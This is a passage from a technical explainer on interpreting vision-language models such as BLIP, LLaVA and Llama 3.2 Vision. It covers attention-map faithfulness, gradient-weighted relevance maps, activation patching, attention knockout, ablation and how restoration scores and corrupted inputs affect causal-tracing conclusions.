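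The same argument applies to cross-attention, with larger numbers. In a BLIP text layer with eight heads, each head uses 577 weights to combine value vectors of 96 numbers each into one output vector of the same length. A small change to the weights leaves this output the same if the change adds up to zero and has no net effect on any of the 96 numbers. Those are 97 conditions on 577 weights, so the weights can move in at least 480 independent directions without changing the output. Every map therefore has many alternatives of the kind that Jain and Wallace looked for. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies. For a given image, the weights depend only on the query, which has 96 numbers, so changing the query can produce only a tiny fraction of those alternatives.

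Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of explanation a person wants. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it describes what the model actually computed. A map that highlights the cow is plausible regardless of what the model computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Bastings and Filippova (2020) go further in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observe that most researchers who use attention as an explanation want to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and they see no compelling reason to use attention for that when saliency methods exist.

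According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that attention combined with its gradient predicted words' importance better than attention alone. They ranked words by each measure, removed them in order of importance, and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped.

### Relevance maps

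*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) builds this combination into a method that traces influence through all of a model's attention layers. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes it as extending to cross-attention an earlier method by the same researchers that handled only self-attention.

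The first step replaces each layer's attention tables with a single table. Let $y$ be the model's score for the answer to explain, such as "brown", and $A_h$ the attention table of head $h$ out of $H$ heads. Then

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\right)^{+}, \qquad \nabla A_h = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h}$$

The gradient $\nabla A_h$ measures how much the score would change if a weight were slightly larger. $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two tables, and the plus sign means that negative results are set to zero before averaging over heads.

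In the cow example, suppose adding 1 to either number in the state at "cow" raises the score for "brown" by 1. The gradient for each attention weight is then the sum of the two numbers in the patch's vector. For the flank, the gradient is 4 in head 1 and 2 in head 2. Multiplying these by the attention weights gives 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. The sky's average is 0.04, so the misleading bright spot disappears. The grass gets 0.3 from head 1 and −0.24 from head 2, which average 0.03. The method sets negative values to zero before averaging, so it gives the grass 0.15 and can overstate any patch whose contributions cancel.

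The second step combines the layers. The method keeps a relevance matrix for each pairing of text ($t$) and image ($i$). Each entry of $R^{ti}$, for example, estimates how much an image token has influenced a text token so far. Before any attention, every token depends only on itself, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start at zero. When the text tokens attend to one another, the updates are

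$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}$$

The second update covers indirect influence, as when "colour" takes in information about the flank from "cow".

When the text tokens attend to the image in a co-attention layer, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\tilde{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\tilde{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$$

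The factor $\tilde{R}^{ii}$ accounts for the earlier mixing among the image tokens, and $\tilde{R}^{tt}$ does the same for the text. The second update covers information from the question that returns to the text through the image tokens. The tilde marks a matrix that has been normalised by subtracting the identity matrix, dividing each row by its sum and adding the identity back. Multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated values small, so without this step a token's own contribution would outweigh what it took in from other tokens. The same rules apply to the image tokens, with $t$ and $i$ exchanged.

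At the end, the row of $R^{ti}$ for the token the model uses to classify the answer contains one score per image region. For a model that processes image and text as one sequence, the method needs only one matrix and the first of these updates.

In an encoder-decoder model, influence runs one way. The encoder's tokens attend only to one another, and the decoder's tokens attend to both one another and the encoder's output. With $e$ for encoder and $d$ for decoder, the method uses $R^{ee}$, $R^{dd}$ and $R^{de}$. There is no $R^{ed}$, because the encoder never receives anything from the decoder, and the update that would use it drops out. The cross-attention update becomes

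$$R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\tilde{R}^{dd})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\tilde{R}^{ee}$$

Chefer and colleagues applied this to DETR, an object detector in which each decoder token stands for one possible object. Each token's row of $R^{de}$ estimates which parts of the image led to that object's detection.

BLIP's image encoder and question encoder fit this case, with the question encoder taking the decoder's role. The answer decoder attends only to question states, so mapping the answer "brown" to the image requires chaining two relevance matrices, much as Yao and colleagues did for the Q-Former.

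Chefer and colleagues tested their maps on LXMERT, the co-attention model, with 10,000 questions from a VQA validation set. They removed image regions a few at a time and measured accuracy after each removal. If a map is right, removing the most relevant regions first should lower accuracy quickly, and removing the least relevant first should keep it high for longer. They ran the same test on the words of the question, and summarised each test by the area under the accuracy curve.

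| Method | Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | Text, least relevant first (higher is better) | Text, most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| Their earlier method | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| Attention in the last layer | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
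| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Attention rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

Partial LRP weights the heads of the last attention layer by their estimated relevance, while Grad-CAM weights them by gradients. Rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers without using gradients.

The new method beats plain attention by about two points in one image test and three in the other, and by 10 or 11 points in the text tests. The image gaps are probably smaller in part because LXMERT can answer many questions without the picture, so even removing every region leaves the accuracy well above zero. The model also receives only 36 object regions, so a rough ranking of them may be good enough.

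Chefer and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. When they stopped adding up relevance across layers, the two image scores became 60.41 and 60.40, so the order of removal made almost no difference. Without normalisation, the score was slightly worse when the least relevant regions were removed first (62.49) and slightly better when the most relevant were removed first (50.60). The LXMERT results therefore support adding up relevance across layers much more strongly than they support normalisation. On DETR, they turned the maps into object outlines and compared these with the true outlines. Average precision was 13.1 with the full method, 11.7 without normalisation and 5.6 for plain attention. They used a lenient threshold for a match and left out small objects.

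### Sharp attention and correct answers

If BLIP's map for "cow" has a single bright spot on the animal, a user might take that as a reason to trust the answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concentrated attention correlates with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The paper uses "cross-attention" to mean the text's attention to image tokens within ordinary self-attention.

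For each layer, they averaged the weights over heads and answer tokens and rescaled them to add up to 1 over the image. They then computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the share of patch $s$. It is 0 if one patch has all the attention and about 6.4 if 576 patches share it equally. They also counted how many separate clumps the most attended patches formed. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the clumps. The confidence intervals ruled out anything beyond about 0.05 in either direction.

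Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking any 30% of an image would probably lower accuracy somewhat, so these drops alone don't show that the patches with the most attention mattered most to the answers.

The maps also contained some information that the two summaries left out. Mann and colleagues trained a network on LLaVA's maps from all 32 layers to tell right answers from wrong ones on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The network reached 0.725, compared with 0.504 for entropy and 0.5 for guessing. A probe on the hidden states of the best layer reached 0.956. The layer made a large difference, since a simple linear probe on the last layer reached only 0.620,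 less than the network trained on the maps. In PaliGemma, the best layer gave only 0.738.

In one example, a dog was wearing a collar and PaliGemma's attention was tightly concentrated on the dog, but the model answered "no" when asked whether the dog had a collar on. The researchers also describe correct answers with scattered attention, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. Widely spread attention is appropriate for such questions, which helps explain why sharpness is such a poor indicator of correctness overall.

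Entropy and clump counts measure how concentrated attention is, but not where it falls. A sharp spot on an outlier patch in the sky counts the same as one on the cow. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating sharpness as a sign of reliability, but weaker evidence about maps that highlight the right object. Mann and colleagues name Llama 3.2 Vision among the models that might behave differently.

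### Maps that hardly change with the word

Lee and colleagues examined cross-attention in the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. They gave the model a 384 by 384 image and plotted each layer's attention weights, summed over its heads, with image tokens along one axis and text tokens along the other. The plots showed vertical stripes because the same image tokens received high weights whatever the text token. The pattern stayed much the same from one cross-attention layer to the next.

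They used this regularity to make the model cheaper to run. In the first cross-attention layer, each head scores every image token by adding up the weights it receives from all the text tokens:

$$p^h_j = \sum_i \alpha^h_{ij}$$

Each head then selects the highest-scoring image tokens, up to a fixed share. The model keeps every token that at least one head selected and drops the rest for all later cross-attention layers. The method needs no retraining. Keeping about half of the image tokens cut the time to the first word by 4.1% for a single input and 19.7% for a batch of 32.

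| Image tokens kept, 11B model | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| Top 15% of each head (37–49% in total) | 71.4 | 1669.1 | 45.3 | 88.3 |
| Every second token (50%) | 71.8 | 1627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Random half (50%) | 67.0 | 1537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

On SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model kept 40.7% of the tokens and lost 1.2 points. But keeping every second token, without using the weights, gave a score of 71.8. An even sample probably works because neighbouring patch embeddings are similar, so each dropped token leaves a similar one beside it, whereas keeping a random half can leave larger gaps.

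The weights were more useful on MME, which tests many separate skills, and on the open-ended questions of LLaVA-Bench, where selecting by attention beat the even sample with fewer tokens. On MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs, Lee and colleagues' comparison of methods uses a setting that trims less, keeping 46.7% of the tokens and scoring 47.3. All of these MMVP scores except the random one are within about three pairs of one another, out of 150, so they don't show which of those methods is better. Overall, the weights carry information about which image tokens the model needs, but the good SEED-Bench score isn't evidence of this. The trimming is also less severe than the percentages suggest, because the later layers work with text states that have already drawn on the complete image in the first cross-attention layer.

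The heads differ a good deal in which tokens they favour, although the striped plots do not show this. If all heads had selected the same tokens, a limit of 15% per head would have kept 15% in total, but it kept 37% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. The heads' choices are still far from independent, since even ten heads choosing at random would together keep about 80%. Adding up attention across heads could also hide differences between words. If one head attended to the flank for "cow" and to the meadow for "grass", and another did the reverse, the sum would be the same for both words.

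Stripes can arise within a single head too. Split the query of word $i$ into the average query over all words, $\bar{q}$, and the word's own deviation from it, $\delta_i$. Its score for patch $j$ is then

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\bar{q} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\delta_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The first term is the same for every word, so if it is much larger than the second, all the rows look alike. A map of such a row mostly shows which patches the head gives high weight to for any text, perhaps because they contain an object or printed words, or because they are outlier patches. It would be wrong to read the map for "cow" as the region the word refers to.

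The word's own part can still be recovered, up to a constant for each word, by taking the logarithm of the weights and subtracting the average over all words. This removes the term that all words share. Suppose that the sky gets 60% of the weight from both "cow" and "the", while the flank gets 10% from "cow" and 5% from "the". Ordinary maps for the two words would both be brightest on the sky. The corrected maps would bring out the flank, which gets twice as much weight from "cow" as from "the".

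Small differences like these may be enough for the model, but it may also work without them. If two words had exactly the same weights in every head, the layer would add the same vector to both. That vector could still affect the two words differently, because each word's state also contains the word itself, and the feed-forward network processes the two together. The vector could summarise the picture, including the cow's colour, the weather and the number of trees, and the model could select from these details after cross-attention, where no attention map can show the selection.

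A simple way to check a cross-attention map is to keep the photograph and change the question. If "What colour is the cow?" and "Is it raining?" produce nearly the same map, the map can't explain why the model answered "brown" to one and "no" to the other.

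## Where and how to intervene

An attention map shows part of what a model computed for one input. To find out whether that part affected the answer, a researcher has to change it while the model runs and compare the answers. In BLIP, the researcher can make the change at any step between the input photograph and the output word "brown".

### Points of intervention

| Point | Example of a change | Question it answers |
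|---|---|---|
| The image | Repaint the cow white | Does the answer depend on the cow's colour? |
| Patch embeddings | Replace the vectors at the cow's position | Does the answer need the information stored at those positions? |
| A head's queries | Use the queries from another question | Does the text affect the answer by directing this head's attention? |
| A head's keys | Use the keys from another image | Does the image affect the answer by directing this head's attention? |
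| A head's values | Use the values from another image | Does the answer depend on what the head retrieves from the patches? |
| A head's output | Replace the vector that the head adds at "cow" | Does this head affect the answer at all? |
| The gate (Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision) | Set it to zero | Does the answer need the image information that enters at this layer? |
| Question encoder's states | Replace the state at "colour" after layer 5 | Does that state contain information that decides the answer? |
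| Answer decoder's states | Replace the state after layer 9 | Has the decoder settled on the answer by that layer? |

In Llama 3.2 Vision, changing the patch embeddings from only the last layer of the image encoder leaves some of the image information in place. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model joins image features from several encoder layers and uses the result as keys and values, whereas LLaVA-OneVision uses only the last layer's features.

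In BLIP's block 0, the queries come from the words alone, so swapping them between two runs with the same question and different photographs changes nothing. From block 1 on, the queries can differ between the two runs because the word states can contain image information.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, separated the effects of queries and keys in Qwen3-VL, a self-attention model. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" They copied activations between runs with different images and questions, chosen so that the model's new answer would show whether they had moved the requested shape, the layout of the panels or the finished answer. In 81.0% of cases, copying the queries of eight heads made the model answer for the shape requested in the other run.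 In 83.1% of cases, copying the keys of eight heads made it give the letter at the position where the requested shape appeared in the other image.

Replacing a hidden state is a much larger change than replacing a head's output. The state at "colour" after layer 5 contains everything the word has accumulated up to that layer, while the head's output is only what one head adds in one layer. Replacing the state can therefore have a large effect even if replacing each head's output has a small one.

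### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. For the cow, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a photograph of a brown cow with the question "What colour is the cow?" and save its internal states. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a photograph of a white cow with the same question and record the probability of "brown". This is the corrupted run.
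3. Run it on the white cow again, but overwrite one state, such as the one at "colour" after layer 5, with the saved state from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the probability of "brown" in this patched run with its probability in the corrupted run.
5. Repeat for the other words and layers.

With eight question tokens and 12 layers, covering BLIP's question encoder takes 96 patched runs per question.

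Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Both photographs here show a cow and both questions ask for a colour. Components that recognise the animal or the type of question do the same thing in both runs, so patching them has no effect even if the answer depends on them.

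Some researchers advise starting with whole states and then moving to smaller parts. If patching single layers has only small effects, some patch several adjacent layers at once. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that on factual questions, the highest effect was typically at least 20% larger when they patched adjacent layers together than when they patched them separately and added up the effects. A result for a window of five layers therefore applies to the whole window and doesn't show that the middle layer is important.

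A patched state normally affects everything computed from it. In path patching, the researcher lets it affect only one chosen component. For example, the researcher can patch the state at "cow" but let only the self-attention at "colour" receive the patched version. This can show whether information about brownness reached "colour" through "cow".

Patching can also copy only part of a state, such as its component along a direction that seems to encode colour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can mislead. The chosen direction may be a mixture of one along which states differ between brown and white cows, but which has no effect on later layers, and another that would affect later layers but is normally inactive. Copying the component along the mixed direction activates the second and changes the answer, although the model doesn't use the mixed direction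 to represent colour.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen tokens to chosen others. *Counting Circuits* (2026) writes attention with the causal mask $M$ inside the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

The researcher knocks out the attention from word $i$ to patch $j$ by also setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives the patch a weight of exactly zero.

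Blocking attention to an image patch before the softmax makes the other weights grow, because they must still add up to 1. For example, if "cow" has weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the flank, the grass and the sky, blocking the flank raises the grass to 0.73 and the sky to 0.27. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the loss of the flank's contribution or the roughly threefold increase in what the word receives from the other two patches.

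The method fails if a researcher blocks every patch in a BLIP cross-attention layer, because all the terms in the softmax become zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Setting the layer's output to zero instead has the intended effect.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs.

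Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly better justified than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector for every photograph, and later layers depend on it. Zeroing the head removes this constant part and may ruin the answer, even though the head carried no information about the particular image. Replacing the head's output with its mean keeps the constant part and removes only what varies. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, likewise warns that zero ablation always takes a model outside its normal range.

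*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. This keeps the values at a realistic size and doesn't require a dataset. But each head has its own part of the layer's final weight matrix, so the same position in two heads' outputs can have unrelated meanings. The average may therefore be as unusual an input to later layers as zeros.

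### Skipping layers for image tokens

In a self-attention model, the language model's layers continue to process the image tokens while the text attends to them. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, used two interventions to separate these processes. In the knockout, they blocked all attention from text tokens to image tokens in a range of layers, but let the image tokens continue to attend to one another. In layer skipping, they blocked the same attention and also copied the image states from the start of the range to its end, so the layers in between did not change them.

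Palacios and colleagues found a range of layers in one of the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 models where removing the attention from text to image did no harm, but skipping the same layers for the image tokens lowered accuracy. Those layers must therefore be preparing the image states for later use.

The comparison can't be made in BLIP or Llama 3.2 Vision. Their image states don't change after the image encoder, so copying them past a few layers has no effect. Researchers can only switch off the cross-attention in those layers. Palacios and colleagues did this in the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, turning selected cross-attention layers on and off.

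### Necessary and sufficient parts

Copying a clean state into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, noising, copies a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the clean state was necessary. They use these names even when the corruption involves no noise, and show that the two methods can give opposite results.

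Suppose the final states of the question tokens "colour" and "cow" both encode that the animal is brown, and the decoder can use either. Copying either clean state into the corrupted run restores "brown", so each is sufficient. Corrupting only one in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other is still intact. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that neither state matters.

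Now suppose the decoder needs both states, perhaps because one encodes the colour and the other which animal it belongs to. Corrupting either one ruins the answer, so each is necessary. Copying just one clean state into the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted.

States late in the model easily pass the sufficiency test. For example, copying all of BLIP's final question states from the clean run always restores the original answer. But these states contain the results of all 12 layers, so the test doesn't show that the last layer did most of the computation that produced the answer.

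Tests of necessity can also underestimate a component because some language models have backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables another head, and then take over part of its function. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the original head would show only about 30% of its normal contribution.

Gandikota and colleagues ran both tests on 16 heads that they suspected of carrying a panel's location from the question to the point where Qwen3-VL writes its answer. When they blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. This rules out general damage as the explanation. To test sufficiency, they let only the suspected heads receive the location from another run, and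 the answer changed to the predicted letter in 89.0% of cases. They had chosen the heads using other image pairs, so a lucky choice can't account for these results.

Such thorough tests are recent for models that handle images. In early 2025, Lin, Basu and colleagues wrote in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that the use of causal tracing in these models was still limited. They also wrote that extracting a circuit, the set of connected components that performs a task, was an open problem.

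### Measuring the effect

Palit and colleagues measured patching in BLIP with a restoration score:

$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the correct answer in that run. A score of 0 means that the patch achieved nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the original probability. If "brown" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, then

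$$\Gamma = \frac{0.45 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.5$$

The score becomes unreliable when the corruption has little effect. Suppose that for another photograph the clean probability is 0.12, the corrupted one 0.10 and the patched one 0.17. Patching adds only 0.07, but the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 0.02, so the score is 3.5. In the first example, where the gap was 0.70, the same gain would have scored 0.1. If nine questions score 0.1 and one scores 3.5, their average is 0.44, and most of it comes from a question on which the corruption barely worked. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out questions with a small gap, or by dividing the average gain by the average gap. If the nine other questions all have a gap of 0.70, the second method gives 0.11.

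Scores can be negative when a patch makes the correct answer even less likely. Palit and colleagues got negative averages at a few corruption settings. Other papers use similar names for different quantities. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) reports a "restoration probability", which is the numerator alone (0.35 in the first example), so its numbers aren't comparable with Palit and colleagues' scores.

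The other common measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible outputs before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit difference compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{brown}) - \text{logit}(\text{white})$$

A difference of 2 means that "brown" is about 7.4 times as probable as "white". The effect of a patch is the change in this difference from the corrupted run to the patched run. Zhang and Nanda divide that change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, as in the restoration score, while Golovanevsky and colleagues do not.

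Equal contributions change the logit difference by equal amounts, but they can change the probability by different amounts. Suppose "brown" and "white" are the only possible answers, the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and three components each add 2. Each accounts for a third of the gap in logits. In probability, however, going from −3 to −1 closes 24% of the gap, going from −1 to 1 closes 51%, and going from 1 to 3 closes 24%. The component that happens to push the model past the halfway point therefore looks about twice as important as each of the others.

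Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right answer's probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so on average no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They missed a harmful head when they used probability but found it with the logit difference.

The logit difference can make damage to the model look like recovery. In the corrupted run, the model confidently answers "white", and the logit difference is −3. A patch that merely damages the model may make all answers about equally likely, which moves the logit difference to 0. On the normalised measure, this is a restoration of 0.5, although the model has recovered no information about the brown cow. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference overall, but recommend also checking the right answer by itself.

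### Choosing the corrupted input

Palit and colleagues corrupted the image by multiplying BLIP's patch embeddings by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. Of these random factors, 42% are negative, and about 70% more than double the magnitude of the number they multiply. The researchers tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5 because weaker noise would make restoring the answer trivial and stronger noise could make it impossible.

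Zhang and Nanda object that such noise removes information but can also give the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so those layers may stop working normally. Their main evidence comes from running GPT-2 small, a text model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Some of the model's attention heads attend to the right name and copy it. In 500 normal sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name.

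Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences in two ways. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer became "John", and the heads attended to "John" just as they had attended to "Mary" before. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. They then restored an earlier group of heads that guides the copying. This brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery, after word replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise, apparently because the noise had disrupted more than the name.

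They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that all results obtained with noise are wrong. Their experiments covered text models with up to 6 billion parameters, so the results don't directly show what happens in BLIP. But BLIP's cross-attention is just as unlikely to have received patch embeddings with reversed signs and several times their usual size during training.

Replacing a word with a similar one avoids the problem, because the corrupted sentence is still a normal sentence. The replacement must have the same number of tokens, so that each state has a counterpart in the other run. Golovanevsky and colleagues corrupted questions such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" by replacing both options with wrong ones from another question. Patching then shows how the model handles the answer options, but doesn't isolate what the model takes from the image, because the image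 stays the same.

For images, the same researchers introduced semantic image pairs, in which two natural images differ in one labelled property and serve as the clean and corrupted inputs. One pair shows a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. Both inputs are normal photographs, and "goat" is the wrong answer needed to compute a logit difference. The question can be the same in both runs, so a researcher can easily swap the states of its words between them. Swapping single patch embeddings makes less sense, because the puppy and the goat may be in different parts of the picture.

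The labels cover only some of what differs between two photographs. The goat may be on a rocky hillside and the puppy in a garden, with different light, distance and camera angle. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds vary, but argue that image encoders recognise objects regardless of small changes in context. Even so, a garden makes a puppy more likely than a goat, so a component that carries information only about the garden could raise the logit of "puppy" and appear to recognise the animal.

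Editing a single image can keep the background constant. Golovanevsky and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint part of a photograph, for instance replacing the sand under a seated man with a chair. Some results had defects such as extra fingers. Wang and colleagues used one tool to outline the object a question is about and another to repaint only that region. They checked the edits by hand and discarded the roughly 10% that had failed or changed something else.

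Wang and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one. This ensures that there is a correct answer to restore, but it means their patching results describe only cases in which the edit changed the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues' results on BLIP have a similar limit because they used only questions that BLIP answered correctly. On SVO-Probes, the dataset that includes the puppy and the goat, BLIP answered 16.1% of questions correctly when an exact match was required.

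The choice of corruption can change the conclusion. In BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues identified different layers when they used noise than when they used semantic image pairs. They trust the pairs more, partly because the pairs highlighted middle layers, which Meng and colleagues' 2022 study of factual knowledge in GPT-2 also did. This is weak support because Meng and colleagues used noise themselves. When Zhang and Nanda repeated that experiment, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. The Stable Diffusion edits provide better support. Their results were very similar to those from the natural pairs, so differences in the background are unlikely to explain the main pattern.

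### What a separate cross-attention module makes easier

In BLIP, the image enters each block of the question encoder through a single term, $\text{CrossAttn}(T', P)$. A researcher can delete this term for one word, one layer or all layers. The deletion doesn't affect self-attention in the same block, which has already run. It may change self-attention in later blocks, but only because the word states no longer contain the deleted information.

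LLaVA uses one softmax for image and text together, so knocking out attention to the image also increases attention to the text. If a word has 30% of its attention weight on the image and 70% on the text, blocking the image raises each of its text weights by 43%. A researcher could instead set the image weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the text weights unchanged. But the weights would then add up to only 0.7, which never happens in normal use.

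Because the patch embeddings are fixed, a researcher can also change the image for one layer only. For example, block 5 of BLIP's question encoder can be given the patch embeddings of the white cow, and every other block those of the brown cow. In LLaVA, changing the image tokens at layer 5 also changes them in all later layers, unless the researcher restores them afterwards.

Deleting the cross-attention in one block doesn't remove information that entered earlier or stop it from entering later. To find out by which block enough image information has entered the question encoder, a researcher can delete the cross-attention from a given block onwards, and start at later blocks until the deletion no longer changes the answer. Deleting it only at the word "colour", in every block, tests whether the answer depends on that word's direct access to the image patches. If the answer stays the same,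 the model can get what it needs from the image through the other words.

Deleting the term can still put a model in a state unlike those in its training. This is less of a concern in Flamingo, which, as Vo notes, keeps most of the language model's parameters fixed. Setting every gate to zero leaves a model close to the original language model, which worked without images. BLIP's question encoder always had an image during its VQA training, so a safer test there is to replace the cross-attention layer's output with its output for another photograph. The words then still receive the kind of input they had in training.

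## Tracing the image through BLIP's question encoder and answer decoder

Palit and colleagues were the first to use activation patching on BLIP, to find which words and layers carry the image information that decides the answer. They adapted the method that Meng and colleagues had used on GPT-2, and in 2023 released what they describe as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. Later experiments and BLIP's architecture both give reasons to doubt their apparent finding that the image hardly matters until the last layers.

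### Colour questions and noisy images

The questions came from COCO-QA, a collection of 123,287 photographs with questions that have one-word answers. Without training BLIP further, Palit and colleagues tested it on three kinds of question. It correctly answered 80.23% of the questions about colour, 26.30% of those about location and 3.27% of those about the number of objects. BLIP tends to write numbers as digits, and its "3" doesn't match the dataset's "three", so the last figure doesn't show that it can't count. Its answers about location also differ in form from the expected ones.

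The researchers used only the colour questions because BLIP answers them well. Their results therefore don't cover counting or location, which may require the model to combine information from several parts of the picture.

The researchers corrupted all 577 patch embeddings of each photograph with multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 5, and left the question unchanged. They then restored one state at a time, at every token and layer, first in the question encoder and then in the answer decoder, and averaged the restoration scores over 200 questions.

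They write that they drew "a single instance of noise" for each image, which could mean one number for the whole picture. If so, the noise would not erase the cow's colour, because every patch embedding would keep its direction or point exactly the opposite way. The noise would multiply all the attention scores by that number, so if the number is negative, each word would attend most to the patches it normally attends to least. In about 8% of cases, the number would fall between 0.5 and 1.5 and corrupt the image only mildly. If the noise instead consists of many independent numbers, it damages the embeddings more thoroughly.

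In the question encoder, only states after layer 11, the last layer, had a substantial effect, and this was true at every token. In the answer decoder, the effect was clearest in layers 9 to 11. Palit and colleagues offer two explanations. BLIP may process the image and the question independently until the end, so that the image isn't relevant to the earlier layers. Alternatively, the earlier layers may use the image, but the final layers override what they contributed.

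The effect at every token could mean that self-attention has spread information about the colour to all the words by the end of the question encoder, even to words like "the". But the noise probably makes all the final question states abnormal, and one normal state may be enough for the decoder to produce a common colour, such as white or brown, without information from the photograph. A researcher could test this second explanation by copying the state from a clean run on a different photograph with the same question. If that raised the probability of "brown" just as much, the original patch only made the decoder's input more normal and didn't supply the colour.

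### Why patches in early layers fade

BLIP's layout could produce the same pattern even if the question encoder picked up the colour in its first few layers. This is an inference from the architecture, and Palit and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose a researcher restores the state at "colour" after layer $l$. Leaving out normalisation, the state that reaches the decoder is

$$x_{11} = x_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{11}\left[\text{SelfAttn}_k + \text{CrossAttn}_k(P^*) + \text{FFN}_k\right]$$

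where $P^*$ is the corrupted image. Only $x_l$ comes from the clean run. Every later block attends to the corrupted image again and adds the result to the restored state. Self-attention also brings in information from the other words, whose states are still corrupted. A patch after layer 5 therefore has six more blocks of corruption ahead of it, while a patch after layer 11 goes straight to the decoder.

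Each of those blocks can do a lot of damage. A random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 has a typical size of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$, so the value vectors of the noisy patches are about five times as long as usual. Like BERT, the question encoder rescales each state after every addition, so a large addition shrinks what was already in the state.

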